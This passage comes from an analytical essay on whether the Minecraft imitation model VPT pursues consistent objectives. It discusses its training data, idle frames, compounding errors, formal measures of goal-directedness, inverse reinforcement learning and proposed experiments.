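In the other 44 per cent of runs, the model didn't reach any pad. Jelley and colleagues think this was mainly because the test differed from the training data. The recordings included thirteen characters, but the test used only one. Each run also began with an empty memory, whereas a recorded player had already been through an opening animation. A model might also fail because it switched between pads on the way, and the published figures don't separate these causes.

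A later stage of the experiment shows that overall proportions can be misleading. Jelley and colleagues trained the model further on 300 successful human runs, 100 for each pad. It then reached a pad 89 per cent of the time and used the three more evenly, as if it were picking a player at random for each run. But only 1 per cent of the runs that reached the right-hand pad came from the two starting points on the right, so whether the model went to that pad depended largely on where it started.

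The mixture formula applies to each history separately, so matching the overall proportions is not enough. This is also a problem for VPT, because some of the variety in its play may come from the different starting worlds and not from a variety of players. A fairer test would start VPT many times from the same spot in the same world and measure how much the runs still differ.

### A clone of two known experts

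Nobody knows the mix of intentions in 70,000 hours of Minecraft videos. In *CrafterDojo*, Park, Cho and Ahn (2025) trained a small counterpart of VPT on data whose composition they controlled. It has the same design as VPT, learns by the same kind of imitation, and plays Crafter, a simple two-dimensional game with gathering, crafting and survival much like Minecraft's.

The clone imitates two agents that the researchers had trained by reinforcement learning, rather than people. Both agents earned rewards for the game's 22 achievements, such as making a stone pickaxe, and lost 10 points for dying. The Gathering expert also earned a tenth of a point for every item it acquired, while the Survival expert did not. The main dataset contains 10,000 runs by each expert, and the clone has no input that specifies which expert to imitate.

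Park and colleagues also trained separate clones on each expert's runs, let them play without instructions, and counted how often each clone made a kind of tool it had already made. Making these duplicates does little for survival, but it gave the Gathering expert extra reward.

| Training data | Repeat tools per run | Average length of run (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Survival expert only | 7.6 | 7,191 |
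| Gathering expert only | 39.5 | 5,398 |
| Both | 20.0 | 6,320 |

The clone of the Gathering expert makes five times as many repeat tools as the clone of the Survival expert, although neither clone has ever received a reward for making one. Making repeat tools helped the Gathering expert earn its reward, and its clone copied the habit.

Park and colleagues trained another expert without the penalty for dying, and it tended to die soon after collecting the available rewards. Its clone also had short runs, averaging 324 steps. The clone was only repeating what the expert did, though an onlooker might conclude that it places little value on survival.

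The clone trained on both experts falls between the other two, as the mixture formula predicts, but all three meanings of "mixture" predict this. If the clone acted like one expert for a whole run, about half its runs would have around 8 repeat tools and the rest around 40. If it switched between the experts every few seconds, or blended them, most runs would have around 20. Park and colleagues published only the averages, which fit either pattern, but they released the models and code, so anyone could count the repeat tools in each run.

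## Where free play departs from the players it imitates

The mixture formula describes an imitator that has learned its data perfectly. Such an imitator would match the people in the videos on every measure, from crafting tables to pauses. VPT's play differs from theirs, partly because the network makes errors and partly because of choices its developers made when preparing the data.

### Idle frames

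Baker and colleagues found that human Minecraft players press no key and don't move the mouse in 35 per cent of frames, which makes inaction more common than any single action. Players wait for something in the game to finish, pause between actions, or leave to get a glass of water. A faithful imitator would be idle at the same rate, but early versions of VPT were often idle in more than 95 per cent of frames.

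The researchers don't explain why. One possible cause is that pauses last many frames, so an idle frame usually follows another idle frame, and a network can predict well by repeating the previous action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) found that imitation-trained models with access to past frames tend to repeat their own previous action when acting on their own. In one simulated walking task, a training method that reduces this repetition raised the average reward from 592 to 1,296.

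The underlying error can be hard to notice. Suppose people act for about two seconds at a time and then pause for one, which leaves them idle 35 per cent of the time. In each frame of a pause, the player has a 5 per cent chance of starting to move again. A model that puts this chance at 0.14 per cent still makes the best single prediction in each of those frames, that the pause will continue. But when the model plays, its pauses last 35 seconds on average, and it is idle 95 per cent of the time.

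To prevent this, the researchers deleted idle frames from the training data. They compared deleting no idle frames, all of them, only pauses of at least three frames, and only pauses of at least 21 frames, or about a second. Deletion generally helped and raised all the crafting rates. Their earlier experiments had favored deleting every idle frame. Deleting pauses of three frames or more worked slightly better than the other options, but the researchers discovered this only after they had trained their largest models, when they could no longer afford to repeat everything.

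Robots can freeze in the same way. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) describes a robot arm that learned from demonstrations that began with the arm standing still. One clone never started the task in 106 of 110 attempts. After the researchers cut the idle beginnings from the same demonstrations and retrained it, it failed to start in 15 of 150.

VPT's foundation model is constantly active in free play partly because OpenAI cut idle frames from its training footage, so this activity is not evidence of drive. By comparison, a person who is idle in 35 per cent of frames is active for 39 minutes of an hour.

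The deletion also removed waiting that had a purpose. Park and colleagues trained their Crafter clone on data that was about half idle steps, and found that deleting all of them made the clone worse at useful waiting, such as sheltering from monsters. So they kept pauses of 20 steps or more, except during sleep, and deleted the shorter ones. The filter that worked best for VPT does nearly the opposite, deleting long pauses and keeping very short ones. If the foundation model never sits out the night in a shelter, this may be because its training data had hardly any examples of sitting still.

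### Labels and action format

The foundation model learned from actions that an inverse dynamics model had inferred from online videos. On contractor recordings held back from training, the inverse dynamics model got 90.6 per cent of keypresses right, and its estimates accounted for 97 per cent of the variance in mouse movement. Nobody can check its accuracy on the online videos, because they come without a record of the keys pressed. Baker and colleagues randomly varied the color, brightness and tilt of the contractor footage during training to prepare the inverse dynamics model for footage that looked different.

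Label errors probably don't explain much of the low crafting rate. The researchers trained inverse dynamics models on different amounts of contractor play, used each one to label the early-game videos, and trained a new clone on each set of labels. The clones crafted nothing unless the labeling model had trained on at least 10 hours of play, and made no crafting tables below 50 hours. Above 100 hours, more play brought little or no improvement. The labeling model used for the foundation model's data had trained on 1,962 hours.

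The action format is another source of error. The early version of VPT decided on each key separately, so it could mix different players' keypresses. This format can also produce idle frames that are absent from the data. If players always press exactly one of ten keys, each equally often, such a model will press none of them 0.9^10, or 35 per cent, of the time. The researchers started with this format, so it may have contributed to the early freezing.

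The obvious remedy, giving every combination of keys and mouse movement its own probability, would require about 520 billion parameters in the network's last layer alone, a thousand times as many as in the whole foundation model. There are more than 120 million combinations of the 20 keys and buttons and 121 mouse movements. The researchers left out combinations that make no sense in the game, such as walking forward and backward at once, and made the direction of the mouse a separate choice. That left 8,641 combinations, which include whether the mouse moves but not where.

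The new format greatly reduced idle frames, but Baker and colleagues describe the two versions' in-game results as fairly comparable. So the old format made the model's play look less human from frame to frame but had little effect on what it achieved.

### Better at predicting videos, worse at playing

During training, the foundation model's loss on online videos held back for testing kept falling. Its loss on the contractors' recordings, which it never trained on, began to rise after the seventh of its 30 passes over the data. Baker and colleagues suggest that the contractors may play differently from people in online videos, or that their recordings may look different. The model's performance in the game did not noticeably decline over the same period.

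The researchers also trained foundation models with 71 million and 248 million parameters. The largest model, with 0.5 billion, predicted the online videos best, and the smallest predicted them worst. But in free play the smallest did best, and even made some wooden tools, which the largest never did. The smallest also had the lowest loss on the contractors' recordings. When the researchers trained all three further on the contractors' house-building, the order reversed, and the largest became best at both prediction and play.

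The researchers' explanation is that the larger models focused too much on visual peculiarities of online video. The test game runs on the same engine as the contractors' recorder, and its picture may differ from the videos people upload. A large model that has learned more about Minecraft could still play badly if the picture differs slightly from its training videos, and a little training on matching footage would fix this. In support, the researchers found that a few steps of training on house-building improved all three models' predictions on a separate set of contractor recordings, and the largest model now did best. They call the investigation "not conclusive".

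The contractors' recorder used the game's darkest brightness setting, while the test game used a brighter one that is common in online videos. Some of the rising loss on the contractors' recordings may therefore reflect darkness that the model never encounters in free play. The largest model also trained for 30 passes, compared with 15 for the smaller ones, but its play did not get noticeably worse as training went on, so the extra passes are unlikely to be the main reason for its poor performance.

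Of these three models, the one that best predicted the players' behavior was the furthest from human crafting rates in free play. If free play were a faithful sample of that behavior, this model should have played most like the players.

The mismatch also affects how to interpret the house model's 213-fold increase in crafting tables. Training on house-building changed whom the model imitates, but it also supplied footage from the right engine and exact records of the keys pressed. The early-game model, which learned from online videos with inferred keys, made only 2.5 times as many tables as the foundation model. Baker and colleagues did not separate these influences, so we can't attribute the whole increase to the contractors' goal of building houses.

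### How small slips compound

The model trains only on situations that players got into, but in free play its situation depends on what it has just done. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of models that act in the physical world, describes a robot that grasps an object slightly askew and ends up in a position that no demonstration covers. The robot is then more likely to make another mistake, which can take it somewhere even less familiar. The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) calls this compounding error.

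When the model crafts, the cursor might land one square off, leaving the planks in an arrangement that matches no recipe. A person would fix this at once, but few videos show the mistake, so the model has few examples of the fix to learn from.

Proficient players need about 970 consecutive actions to get a crafting table. A model with a one in 1,000 chance of a fatal slip at each action would get through all 970 in 38 per cent of attempts. With a chance of one in 100, it would succeed about once in 17,000 attempts. Most real slips are not fatal, though, and beginners' videos contain plenty of mistakes and recoveries to learn from. A player whose aim drifts off a tree can simply turn back to it, but slips are harder to correct in a crafting menu, with its small squares. This difference fits the sharp drop that Hafner and colleagues found, from logs in 82 per cent of hours to planks in 31 per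 cent, although a model with no use for planks might produce the same drop.

How fast errors grow depends on the task. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) analyzes continuous control, such as moving a robot's joints. In some of these problems, a clone's error when it acts on its own is exponentially larger than its error on the demonstrations. Whether this happens depends on how sensitive the system is to small disturbances.

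There is a more optimistic result for the kind of loss used to train VPT. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) proves that, with probability at least 1 − *δ*,

$$D_H^2\left(\mathbb{P}^{\hat{\pi}}, \mathbb{P}^{\pi^\star}\right) \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The left side is the squared Hellinger distance between the clone's runs and the demonstrator's, which is zero if both produce every possible run with the same probability. On the right, *n* is the number of demonstrated runs and |Π| is the number of policies that training chooses among. Run length does not appear, so with enough demonstrations, a clone need not drift further from the demonstrator just because it plays longer.

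VPT doesn't meet the conditions for this result. The bound compares runs in the same environment and requires the demonstrator's own policy to be among the candidates. VPT's test game may look different from the videos, its labels contain errors, its data lacks the idle frames, and its network remembers only a few seconds. The paper's guarantees for long runs also require demonstrators who always act the same way in the same situation, and Minecraft players don't. Errors could therefore compound in VPT, but nobody has measured how much they do.

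### How much human variety clones keep

In other settings, several research teams have measured how closely clones reproduce the range of human behavior. Petitbois, Portelas and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Learning of Controllable Diverse Behaviors*, used a simulated robot arm that has to pass six obstacles by any of 24 routes. People had demonstrated each route four times. For each route, the researchers compared the share of the clone's runs that took it with the share of the human demonstrations, then added up the differences. A total of 0 means identical shares, and 2 means no overlap.

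A plain clone completed the task every time but scored 1.917, which is the score of a clone that always takes the same route (2 × 23/24). Three clones that sample from a range of actions, as VPT does, scored between 0.53 and 0.90. Half the score is the share of runs that would have to switch routes to match the people, so 27 to 45 per cent of these clones' runs would have to switch. Some of that is chance, since even a perfect imitator would score nearly 0.4 on average in a test of 100 runs. But when the demonstrations favored some routes over others, the same three clones scored between 1.26 and 1.34, while completing the task at least 99 per cent of the time. Sampling preserves more variety than always choosing one action, but it doesn't guarantee the right proportions.

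Kanervisto, Bignell and colleagues (2025), in *World and Human Action Models towards gameplay ideation*, found a closer match. They trained a model on about 500,000 recorded sessions of *Bleeding Edge* to predict the picture and the players' controller actions. The overall mix of actions it generated was almost as close to the human mix as two random samples of human actions were to each other. This test is lenient because it ignores timing, so a model could score well by pressing each button as often as people do, but at the wrong moments. Each sequence was also only 100 actions long, about ten seconds, and took place in video the model generated, not in the game.

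It is especially hard to learn when to do something that is rarely done. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, studied clones of people playing Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own and give each other hints. They compared how often each kind of play failed with how often it should fail if players used only the literal content of the hints. A much lower failure rate than predicted suggests that partners share an unspoken convention.

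A clone trained on 1,700 human games learned the most common convention about as well as a strong AI player, but it did not retain the rare ones. When a hint about one card's color prompted people to play a different card, they failed 61 percentage points less often than the literal prediction, but the clone did no better than that prediction. When people played their newest card without any hint about it, they failed 49 points less often than predicted. The clone made few such plays, and 95.5 per cent of them failed, 32 points more than predicted. Fukushima and Puphal observe that the clone had learned to play such a card but not when people do it.

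A second clone, trained in the same way on games by the AI player, kept most of that player's pattern, so the method can copy conventions. The clone of human players lost the conventions that were rare in its training data, regardless of how much they helped. The second clone became more accurate when trained on more games, so a larger set of human games might also preserve the rare conventions.

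Crafting is rare in Minecraft footage too. Even the contractors made only 5.44 crafting tables an hour. If each took ten seconds in the menu, that would be about 1.5 per cent of their time. The comparison with the Hanabi clones is loose because VPT had vastly more data, but it suggests how a model could learn to chop wood well and craft badly. Almost every video has long stretches of chopping, while crafting takes up a few seconds here and there.

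### What a low crafting rate can show

The foundation model makes 0.19 crafting tables an hour, and it usually abandons its logs. This low rate doesn't by itself show whether the model lacks the objective of making a table. A model with that objective might also fail if it had trouble using the menu, if the picture was unfamiliar, or if it couldn't recover from a misplaced click.

Of the three model sizes, the 71-million-parameter model made some wooden tools and the 0.5-billion one made none, yet the larger of these two did better after a little training on contractor footage. A difference in how well they handled the picture explains this more simply than a difference in preference for tools.

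Imperfect imitation can also make a model look more purposeful than it is. Deleting idle frames from the training data makes it look busy, and a tendency to repeat its last action could keep it hitting a tree for longer than a person would.

Counting the model's attempts to craft a table would be more informative than counting the tables it makes. If the model was trying to make a table but was clumsy, it would open its inventory soon after collecting logs, move the cursor towards the crafting grid, and try again when a click missed. If it wasn't trying, it would open the inventory no more often with logs than without. Baker and colleagues' game software records whether a menu is open, but neither they nor Hafner and colleagues published how often the foundation model tried to craft and failed.

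## What would count as a consistent objective

A count of VPT's failed attempts to craft a table would be useful only if we knew what it means for a network that predicts keypresses to attempt something. Here, an objective is an outcome that steers behavior, so that the behavior changes when the way to reach that outcome changes. For example, a person who wants wood and can't reach the nearest tree goes to another one. An objective is consistent if it stays the same from minute to minute and from one world to the next.

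### The argument from order

The case for an objective in free play has two premises and a conclusion:

1. VPT's play is ordered towards tools and food.
2. The best explanation of such order is an aim.
3. So VPT has an aim.

The first premise is accurate about food but overstates the model's toolmaking, since the foundation model never made a wooden pickaxe in 1,000 hours of testing. The second premise is a bigger problem, because the technology tree forces every player to get logs, planks and a crafting table in that order. A program that hit things and clicked on recipes at random would rarely make a table, but when it did, it would follow the same order. Given a crafted table, the probability of this order is 1 with or without an aim, so the order isn't evidence for either explanation.

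Some of the regularity in when VPT eats also comes from the game's rules. Players can't eat most foods in Minecraft while the hunger bar is full, so VPT will eat those foods only when the bar has room, regardless of how it chooses its actions.

Better evidence would come from choices the game doesn't force, such as how soon one step follows another. VPT usually leaves the logs it collects unused, and in tests by Hafner and colleagues, at most 6 per cent of the hours in which it obtained planks also included a crafting table. A player who wanted tools would rarely stop at logs or planks, unless they found the crafting menu very difficult.

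Some of VPT's behavior, such as pillar jumping, has an order that the game doesn't enforce and chance can't explain. An aim is probably part of the explanation, but it may be the aim of the people in its training videos. Dharna and colleagues note that human strategies take account of long-term goals, such as by not leaving behind a crafting table the player will need later. A network can copy such a habit without having the goal behind it.

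To repair the second premise, we need to say what it takes for the model itself to have a goal. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several accounts, and whether VPT counts as having a goal depends on which one we use.

### Goals as a way of predicting

The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that we may treat a system as having beliefs and desires when doing so helps us to predict it, an approach he calls the intentional stance. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of his examples. A falling stone doesn't qualify, because "it wants to reach the ground" fails to predict the curve of its fall, and Newton's laws do better. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "it keeps the room near 20 degrees" and "it turns on the heating below 20 degrees" are about equally simple. A game-playing computer clearly qualifies, because "it wants to win" is a far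 shorter description than a list of its weights.

For the last case, Orseau and colleagues cite the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. This network picks moves without searching ahead, so it can be natural to take the intentional stance even toward a purely reactive system. The comparison with VPT is useful because both first learned by imitating human play. But the Go players were all trying to win, so a network that copies them will usually play as if it were trying to win too. Minecraft players share no such goal. Saying that VPT "wants wood" predicts its behavior quite well while a tree fills the screen, but doesn't explain why it then walks off without using the logs.

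Orseau and colleagues turned the intentional stance into a calculation. They compare two descriptions of a system's actions. A "device" follows a rule from inputs to outputs, while an "agent" pursues some goal, with occasional mistakes. If each description starts with a probability of one half, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{actions}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

Here *M_g* is the probability of the observed actions averaged over all the goals considered, and *M_d* is their probability averaged over all the device rules.

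The test used a small grid with walls and four colored balloons. An agent's possible goals were the balloons, while a device's rules could use only the last move and whatever was directly ahead. When the system went straight to a balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 in favor of an agent. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, they were more than 200 million to 1 in favor of a device. A system that followed the walls was also classed as a device, because "turn right when there is a wall ahead" describes its behavior more simply than the goal of avoiding walls that an onlooker might see in it. VPT's tree-chopping might have an equally simple description, such as "keep attacking while there is a trunk in the middle of the screen."

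In another of their tests, which is closer to free play, the system headed for one balloon, then changed course for another before arriving. The calculation favored a device by about a trillion to one if it allowed only one goal for the whole run, but an agent by about 700 trillion to one if it allowed goals to change. The result of the same comparison on an hour of VPT's play could therefore depend on whether we let the goal change.

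In the scheme that Orseau and colleagues use, each change of goal at step *t* divides the probability of the agent description by about *t*, and again by the number of goals to choose from. Half an hour into free play, *t* is 36,000. If VPT's apparent goal changed every five seconds, or 100 actions, each goal would have to make up for that factor of 36,000 within its 100 actions. To do so, it would need to predict each action with at least 11 per cent more probability than the best device rule does. That could well happen, but the result would be a long list of brief goals. To count as consistent, an objective would have to make the agent description more probable than the device description without any changes of goal.

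### Agents as systems that would adapt

Calculations of this kind use only what a system actually does. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that this can mistake an accidental effect for an objective. A rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly is the best possible object for stopping the water, yet it isn't trying to stop anything. The rock would stay the same if the pipe were wider, whereas a company that sets prices to maximize profit would change them if its customers became more sensitive to price. Kenton and colleagues therefore define agents as systems that would adapt their behavior if their actions affected the world differently.

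Their example is a mouse on a patch of ice between two squares. The mouse reaches the square it heads for 75 per cent of the time and slips to the opposite one otherwise. There is cheese in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand one with probability 0.1. Heading right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and heading left gets it with probability 0.30. If the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way 75 per cent of the time, a mouse that wants cheese will start heading left once it has had time to learn about the ice, while a mouse that only has a habit of heading right will keep doing so.

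By this test, a thermostat alone isn't an agent. If someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat together with its design process does count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning. A trained network with fixed weights is generally not an agent, but the training process is, because training in a changed environment would produce different behavior.

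The foundation model also has fixed weights, so it generally wouldn't count either. Counting its training process as part of the system helps less than it does with reinforcement learning. Suppose trees in the test game stopped giving wood. Reinforcement learning in that game would soon produce a model that left trees alone. Behavioral cloning on the same 70,000 hours of video would still produce a model that chops them, because the network never plays the game during training. The system would adapt only if we also included the people in the videos, who would have stopped chopping, and the researchers, who might have chosen other footage. So on this account, most of the goal-directedness in VPT's play belongs to the players and researchers.

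VPT's input covers the last 6.4 seconds of play, and it might still adapt within that time. If someone reversed the mouse, so that moving it left turned the view right, the frames would show every turn going the wrong way. A person would correct for this after some fumbling. If VPT did too, it would pass a small version of the test without any change to its weights.

### Scoring goal-directedness

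A yes-or-no definition can't express that one system is more goal-directed than another. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a score for this, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). Like Dennett, they ask how well a goal predicts behavior, but they compare the prediction with pure chance:

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi^{\text{me}}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi^{\text{me}}(D \mid \text{Pa}_D) - \log\frac{1}{|\text{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

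The policy *π* is the system's actual behavior, and *U* is a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is. *D* is a decision, Pa_D is the information available when the system makes it, and |dom(D)| is the number of options. *π*^me is a hypothetical policy that achieves a given average utility and otherwise acts as randomly as possible. The maximum is over all levels of average utility, so a system that pursues *U* poorly can still score above zero. The expectation 𝔼 averages over what the real system does.

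Suppose a mouse can go left or right, sees where the cheese is, and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The imaginary pursuer that best predicts the mouse also goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The average log probability of its predictions is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random gives log ½ = −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behavior is just as unlikely to be an accident.

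Reaching a hard goal is stronger evidence that a model is aiming for it than reaching an easy one. MacDermott and colleagues tested the score on a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff to avoid and a target to reach. When they enlarged the target from one square to four, the best policy's score fell, because more policies would now reach the target without aiming for it. By the same logic, picking up dirt in Minecraft is weak evidence that a model aims to collect it, while regularly making pickaxes would be much stronger evidence that it aims to make them.

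For VPT, however, pure chance is too weak a baseline. Random keypresses practically never fell a tree, so a model that chops trees will score above zero for the goal of getting wood. Two systems that behave identically in the same game also get identical scores, even if one would stop chopping once wood became useless and the other would continue. MacDermott and colleagues recognize this limit and suggest that observing how behavior responds to interventions could separate true goals from spurious ones.

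The score also takes a lot of computation. Calculating it for the goal of making a pickaxe would require working out how a hypothetical agent with that goal would play at every level of competence, which is about as hard as training a new Minecraft agent. MacDermott and colleagues calculated it only for small grids.

### Many objectives fit the same play

Even unlimited recordings of free play wouldn't be enough to determine the model's objective, because many rewards fit the same behavior. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) names this problem, degeneracy, as a key issue in inverse reinforcement learning, the task of working backwards from behavior to the reward it maximizes. In the extreme case, where the reward is zero for everything, every way of playing Minecraft is optimal because none can earn more than zero.

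The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah makes the related point that for any behavior, we can write down a utility function that the behavior maximizes. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground. The creature perfectly maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever it in fact does. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarizes Shah's argument as saying that maximizing a utility function doesn't make behavior goal-directed, because all behavior maximizes some utility function and not all behavior is goal-directed. The comment accepts this argument as sound but objects that Shah overlooks a link between coherent choices and goals.

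We can rule out the twitching example by allowing only utility functions over outcomes, such as having a pickaxe, and not over actions. MacDermott and colleagues do this. They warn that any policy without randomness is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, and conclude that scoring a language model on the text it writes wouldn't be insightful. Scoring VPT on its own keypresses wouldn't be insightful either.

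Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that another remedy, preferring simple objectives, is not enough when we don't know how competent the system is. They divide behavior into a reward *R*, which is the system's objective, and a planner *p*, which turns that objective into actions and includes all the system's mistakes. We see only the resulting policy, *π* = *p*(*R*), and for any reward, some planner produces that policy.

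Some of these pairs are absurd but very simple. One combines a reward of zero with a planner that produces *π* regardless of the reward. Another gives a reward of 1 for doing whatever *π* does, with a planner that takes the best immediate reward. A third reverses both parts of the second, so that the system is penalized for everything it does and always picks the worst option. All three take hardly more space to describe than the behavior itself. A sensible account of somebody's wants and weaknesses takes more space, so a preference for simplicity favors the absurd pairs.

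The foundation model's low crafting rate could mean that the model is clumsy or that it is indifferent to crafting. The rate is also consistent with the model wanting to avoid tables and nearly always succeeding. That last explanation is absurd, but we reject it because of what we know about players and training, since the count alone doesn't rule it out.

More varied observations help only under certain conditions. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that watching a system pursue the same reward in sufficiently different environments narrows down what the reward can be. But they assume that the system mixes reward-seeking with a known form of randomness. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption and show that no number of environments is then enough to identify the reward. An experiment on VPT therefore has to test what the model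 can do as well as what it tends to do.

### Four candidate objectives

Chopping a tree fits almost any objective a Minecraft player could have. The table below sets out four candidates with more specific predictions.

| Objective | What it predicts | What the record shows | How inability could hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb the technology tree | Planks soon after logs, then one table, then a pickaxe | Most logs unused, few tables, no pickaxes | The model may misclick in menus |
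| Survive | Eating when hungry, avoiding falls and drowning, sheltering at night | Eats and fights zombies; no shelters reported; no published death rate | Its training data had few examples of waiting in safety |
| Explore | Steady movement into new territory | Swims, crosses rough ground and opens village chests; no published distances | It can't remember where it was ten seconds ago |
| Act like a player | Human rates of every activity | Human kinds of activity, but far less crafting than contractors | Any weakness of the network makes it less like a player |

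**Climbing the technology tree.** The model probably makes crafting tables in batches, which counts against this objective. If it turns 44 planks into eleven tables, ten of them don't help it reach the next tool. Their wood could have made ten wooden pickaxes, since each takes three planks and two sticks, or four planks' worth of wood. But one wrong click could make the whole batch, so the extra tables might be accidental.

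It is hard to separate "can't" from "won't" in the model's behavior. When Baker and colleagues trained the foundation model further with rewards, it learned to build furnaces but never to smelt iron in them. They think the foundation model's initial probability of smelting was too low, even when it had all the materials. In a model trained to imitate players, a low probability doesn't distinguish lack of skill from lack of interest. If players rarely smelt in similar situations, the model will rarely smelt, and it will also have had few examples to learn the skill from.

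Survival is one possible objective, since eating and killing zombies both help keep a player alive. But a cautious player would often run from a zombie, and people in videos also kill zombies for fun or for experience points. The model's death rate would be more informative, especially compared with that of beginners. A high death rate wouldn't rule out this objective, because the model might be trying to survive but playing badly.

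If VPT were consistently exploring, it should end up farther from its starting point than if it were wandering aimlessly. Walking speed in Minecraft is about 4.3 blocks a second, so an hour in a straight line covers about 15,500 blocks. A walker who picks a new direction at random every ten seconds will typically end the hour only about 800 blocks from the start. Baker and colleagues didn't publish how far VPT travels. A short distance would be ambiguous, because VPT's memory is so short that it might circle back to places it has no record of visiting, even while exploring.

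**Acting like a player** is close to the trivial objective of doing whatever one does, but not quite trivial, because VPT could fail at it and partly does. As a description, it means that each action has roughly the probability it would have for a player in the same situation, which is what the imitation loss trains for. As an objective, it would mean that the model steers towards being like a player over time and corrects itself when it drifts away. A model with that objective would start moving again after standing still for too long, which the early, mostly idle versions of VPT failed to do. The description fits free play fairly well, but nothing in the record supports the objective.

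### Experiments that could tell them apart

An experimenter could start VPT many times from the same spot in the same saved world, change one thing, such as hunger, and compare the runs. Every run would start with cooked meat in the row of carried items, but the hunger bar would be at two out of ten in half the runs and nine out of ten in the rest. The game allows eating at both levels, so any difference in how much VPT eats would come from the model. If VPT eats no more at two than at nine, either it isn't trying to stay fed or it can't read the bar in the small image it receives.

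If VPT does eat more when its hunger bar is at two, that fits both an objective of surviving and imitation of players, who eat when hungry. To tell these apart, the experimenter would have to change what food does, as Kenton and colleagues' definition suggests. For example, meat could empty the hunger bar instead of filling it. Players never encountered such meat, so a model that imitates them should keep eating, and might eat faster as the bar fell, whereas a model with the objective of surviving should stop after a few bites. Eating one item takes 1.6 seconds, so the effects of up to four items would fit within VPT's memory.

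Supplying items would help test whether the model is trying to advance through the technology tree. Some runs could begin with logs, others with planks, and others in front of an open crafting table with planks and sticks already in the inventory. Each start removes one more obstacle to making a wooden pickaxe. If the model still fails to make one, clumsiness is a good explanation when it puts the sticks and planks in the wrong squares, but a poor one when it closes the menu and walks away without moving the cursor towards them.

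The experimenter could also give the model an iron pickaxe in the first minute, next to a tree. If the model were trying to advance through the technology tree, it would have no reason to start again with wood. But if it imitates players, it might well chop the tree, because its training videos show many players doing that in the first minute and very few who already have an iron pickaxe.

A fork in a tunnel would be enough to test whether exploration is a consistent objective. The model would have just walked through one branch but not the other, and the two would have to look alike. The whole test would have to fit into six seconds, since otherwise the model might fail to choose the new branch only because it had forgotten the old one.

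Because VPT acts partly at random, such tests need many runs. Suppose supplying logs raised the share of hour-long runs in which it makes a crafting table from 1.7 to 5 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that increase, an experimenter would need about 460 runs with the logs and 460 without. This is quite feasible, since Baker and colleagues ran 2,500.

Jucys and colleagues gave the reward-trained model logs in some runs and an iron pickaxe in others, but no one appears to have published any of these experiments on the foundation model. The closest thing is Baker and colleagues' remark about smelting, which they inferred from a failure in reward training. They did not report testing it by giving the foundation model the ore, fuel and furnace.

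## How long an intention can last

The foundation model's context window covers 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds of play. An hour of free play takes 72,000 actions, so an intention formed at the start would have to last about 560 times as long as the window to affect the end. A person who decides in the first minute to build a house can still be working on it an hour later.

If the model had a 1 per cent chance of dropping the intention in each window, the intention would last the hour in about one run in 280. For the intention to have an even chance of lasting the hour, the model would have to carry it from one window to the next 99.88 per cent of the time.

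This arithmetic applies only to intentions that arise during play. An objective built into the weights would need no memory, because the weights are the same at every step. The reward-trained model may have such an objective. When it succeeds in making a diamond pickaxe, it goes through much the same steps each time, over 3 to 10 minutes, or 28 to 94 windows.

It is hard for the model to take on one player's intention early in a run and keep it. The intention would differ from run to run while the weights stay the same, so the network's memory or the game world would have to preserve it.

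### What passes from one step to the next

VPT contains a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. At each step, the network turns the new frame into a list of numbers. Each of its four attention layers then computes three more lists, called a query, a key and a value. The layer compares the new query with the keys of recent frames, weights each frame by how well its key matches, and adds up the frames' values using those weights. It caches the keys and values so it doesn't have to reprocess old frames, and discards the oldest as new ones arrive.

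This cache is the network's whole memory, so the model has no separate place to record a goal. *Built-in Models*, a guide by CraftJarvis, a research team that builds Minecraft agents, gives an example program for running VPT. The program starts with an empty memory and runs for 1,200 steps, or one minute of play. At each step, it passes the model the current frame and the memory, and gets back an action and an updated memory.

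The cache can carry information somewhat further than 128 frames. Baker and colleagues trained the foundation model in the style of Transformer-XL, a language-model design in which each segment of text can draw on cached results from the one before. As *Transformer-XL* (2019) explains, information can then pass from segment to segment. In VPT, the top layer can read a cached result from 128 frames ago, which the network computed partly from results 128 frames older still. With four layers, this chain ends after about 4 × 128 = 512 frames, or 25.6 seconds. For later steps in a run,

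$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_1, \ldots, o_t) = \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{t-511}, \ldots, o_t)$$

If two runs have the same last 512 frames, the model gives the same action probabilities in both, whatever happened earlier. Training of this kind usually treats cached results from earlier segments as fixed, so it doesn't directly teach the network to store information for later ones.

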